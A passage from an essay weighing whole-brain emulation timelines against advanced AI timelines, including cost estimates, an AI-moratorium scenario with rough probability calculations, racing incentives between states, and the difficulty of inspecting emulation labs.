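Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. In the summary of their report, they expect emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, to be possible within the decade, and call data the main obstacle. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. For large brains, they expect such recordings to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry.

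Schons suggests that the first convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, with a human emulation following by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates are optimistic and assume that insect-sized emulations succeed first. The human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Eon Systems, the start-up that claims to have emulated a fly, is much more ambitious. It planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder.

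Even the late 2040s may be too early to emulate a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any one person's memories or character. A project could not choose a trustworthy individual to copy, and the result might be more like Emma, the averaged mind in Bradley and Saad's story, than like a colleague people already knew.

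Advanced AI could speed up the work, but Schons doubts it would speed up every stage, since many involve handling tissue. The 2026 assessment reaches a similar conclusion even for AI more capable than any human. Working out how neurons change as they learn would take three to 12 months, partly because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take two to four more. Since each stage depends on the one before, the author thinks the whole process could take six months if everything went right, but more realistically over a year.

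The assessment's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If that is roughly right, AI is likely to come before emulation, the reverse of the order Bostrom considered. Emulation would come first only if AI progress stalled for decades or governments spent on emulation at roughly the rate companies now spend on AI.

### If AI comes first

If developers build advanced AI first and nobody stops them from improving it, human-derived minds can do very little for safety. The race would be over, or nearly over, before the first emulation existed. Emulations would compete with AI systems that did the same work much more cheaply, so a developer in a hurry would have no reason to wait for them. Spillover would also matter less. The essay against emulation research accepts that once AI developers have discovered the brain's most powerful methods, an emulation project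 has little left to teach them.

The remaining possibility is an AI moratorium, in which governments recognise the danger and halt further development while allowing existing AI to help with emulation. The assessment treats this as the strongest case for investing in emulation now, but still finds it weak. A $100 million investment would bring emulations forward by only about nine days, because AI could redo most of the early research. The gain would matter only if the moratorium were going to collapse within those nine days. If emulations take a year to build, the chance of that is at most about 0.9%, and the assessment uses an estimate of 0.3%.

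The author then supposes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10% chance that states could agree on a halt. If having emulations in time lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, the investment would lower it by about three in a million. This result is a product of guesses, and raising both 10% chances to 50% would make it 25 times as large.

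The original question about racing would also matter most under a moratorium on AI development. Emulation would then be the legal way to get ahead, and states might shift their rivalry to it. Their projects would probably rely on similar AI tools, which could leave them closely matched. In the race model, when everyone's capability is public, a leader with a small margin takes few precautions.

A project would also be racing to finish before the moratorium ended. If the moratorium were equally likely to collapse in any month and lasted 12 months on average, a project that took 12 months would have a 37% chance of finishing in time, and one that took six months would have a 61% chance. Skipping the tests on mice would save two to four months but reduce fidelity somewhat. A project might skip them to meet the deadline even if no rival were close.

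The halt would also be hard to enforce. A laboratory emulating a brain and one secretly building neuromorphic AI would need many of the same neuron models and the same computers, so inspectors would have to understand the research well enough to tell the two apart. If an emulation project succeeded, inspectors would also have to check what the emulated researchers were working on.
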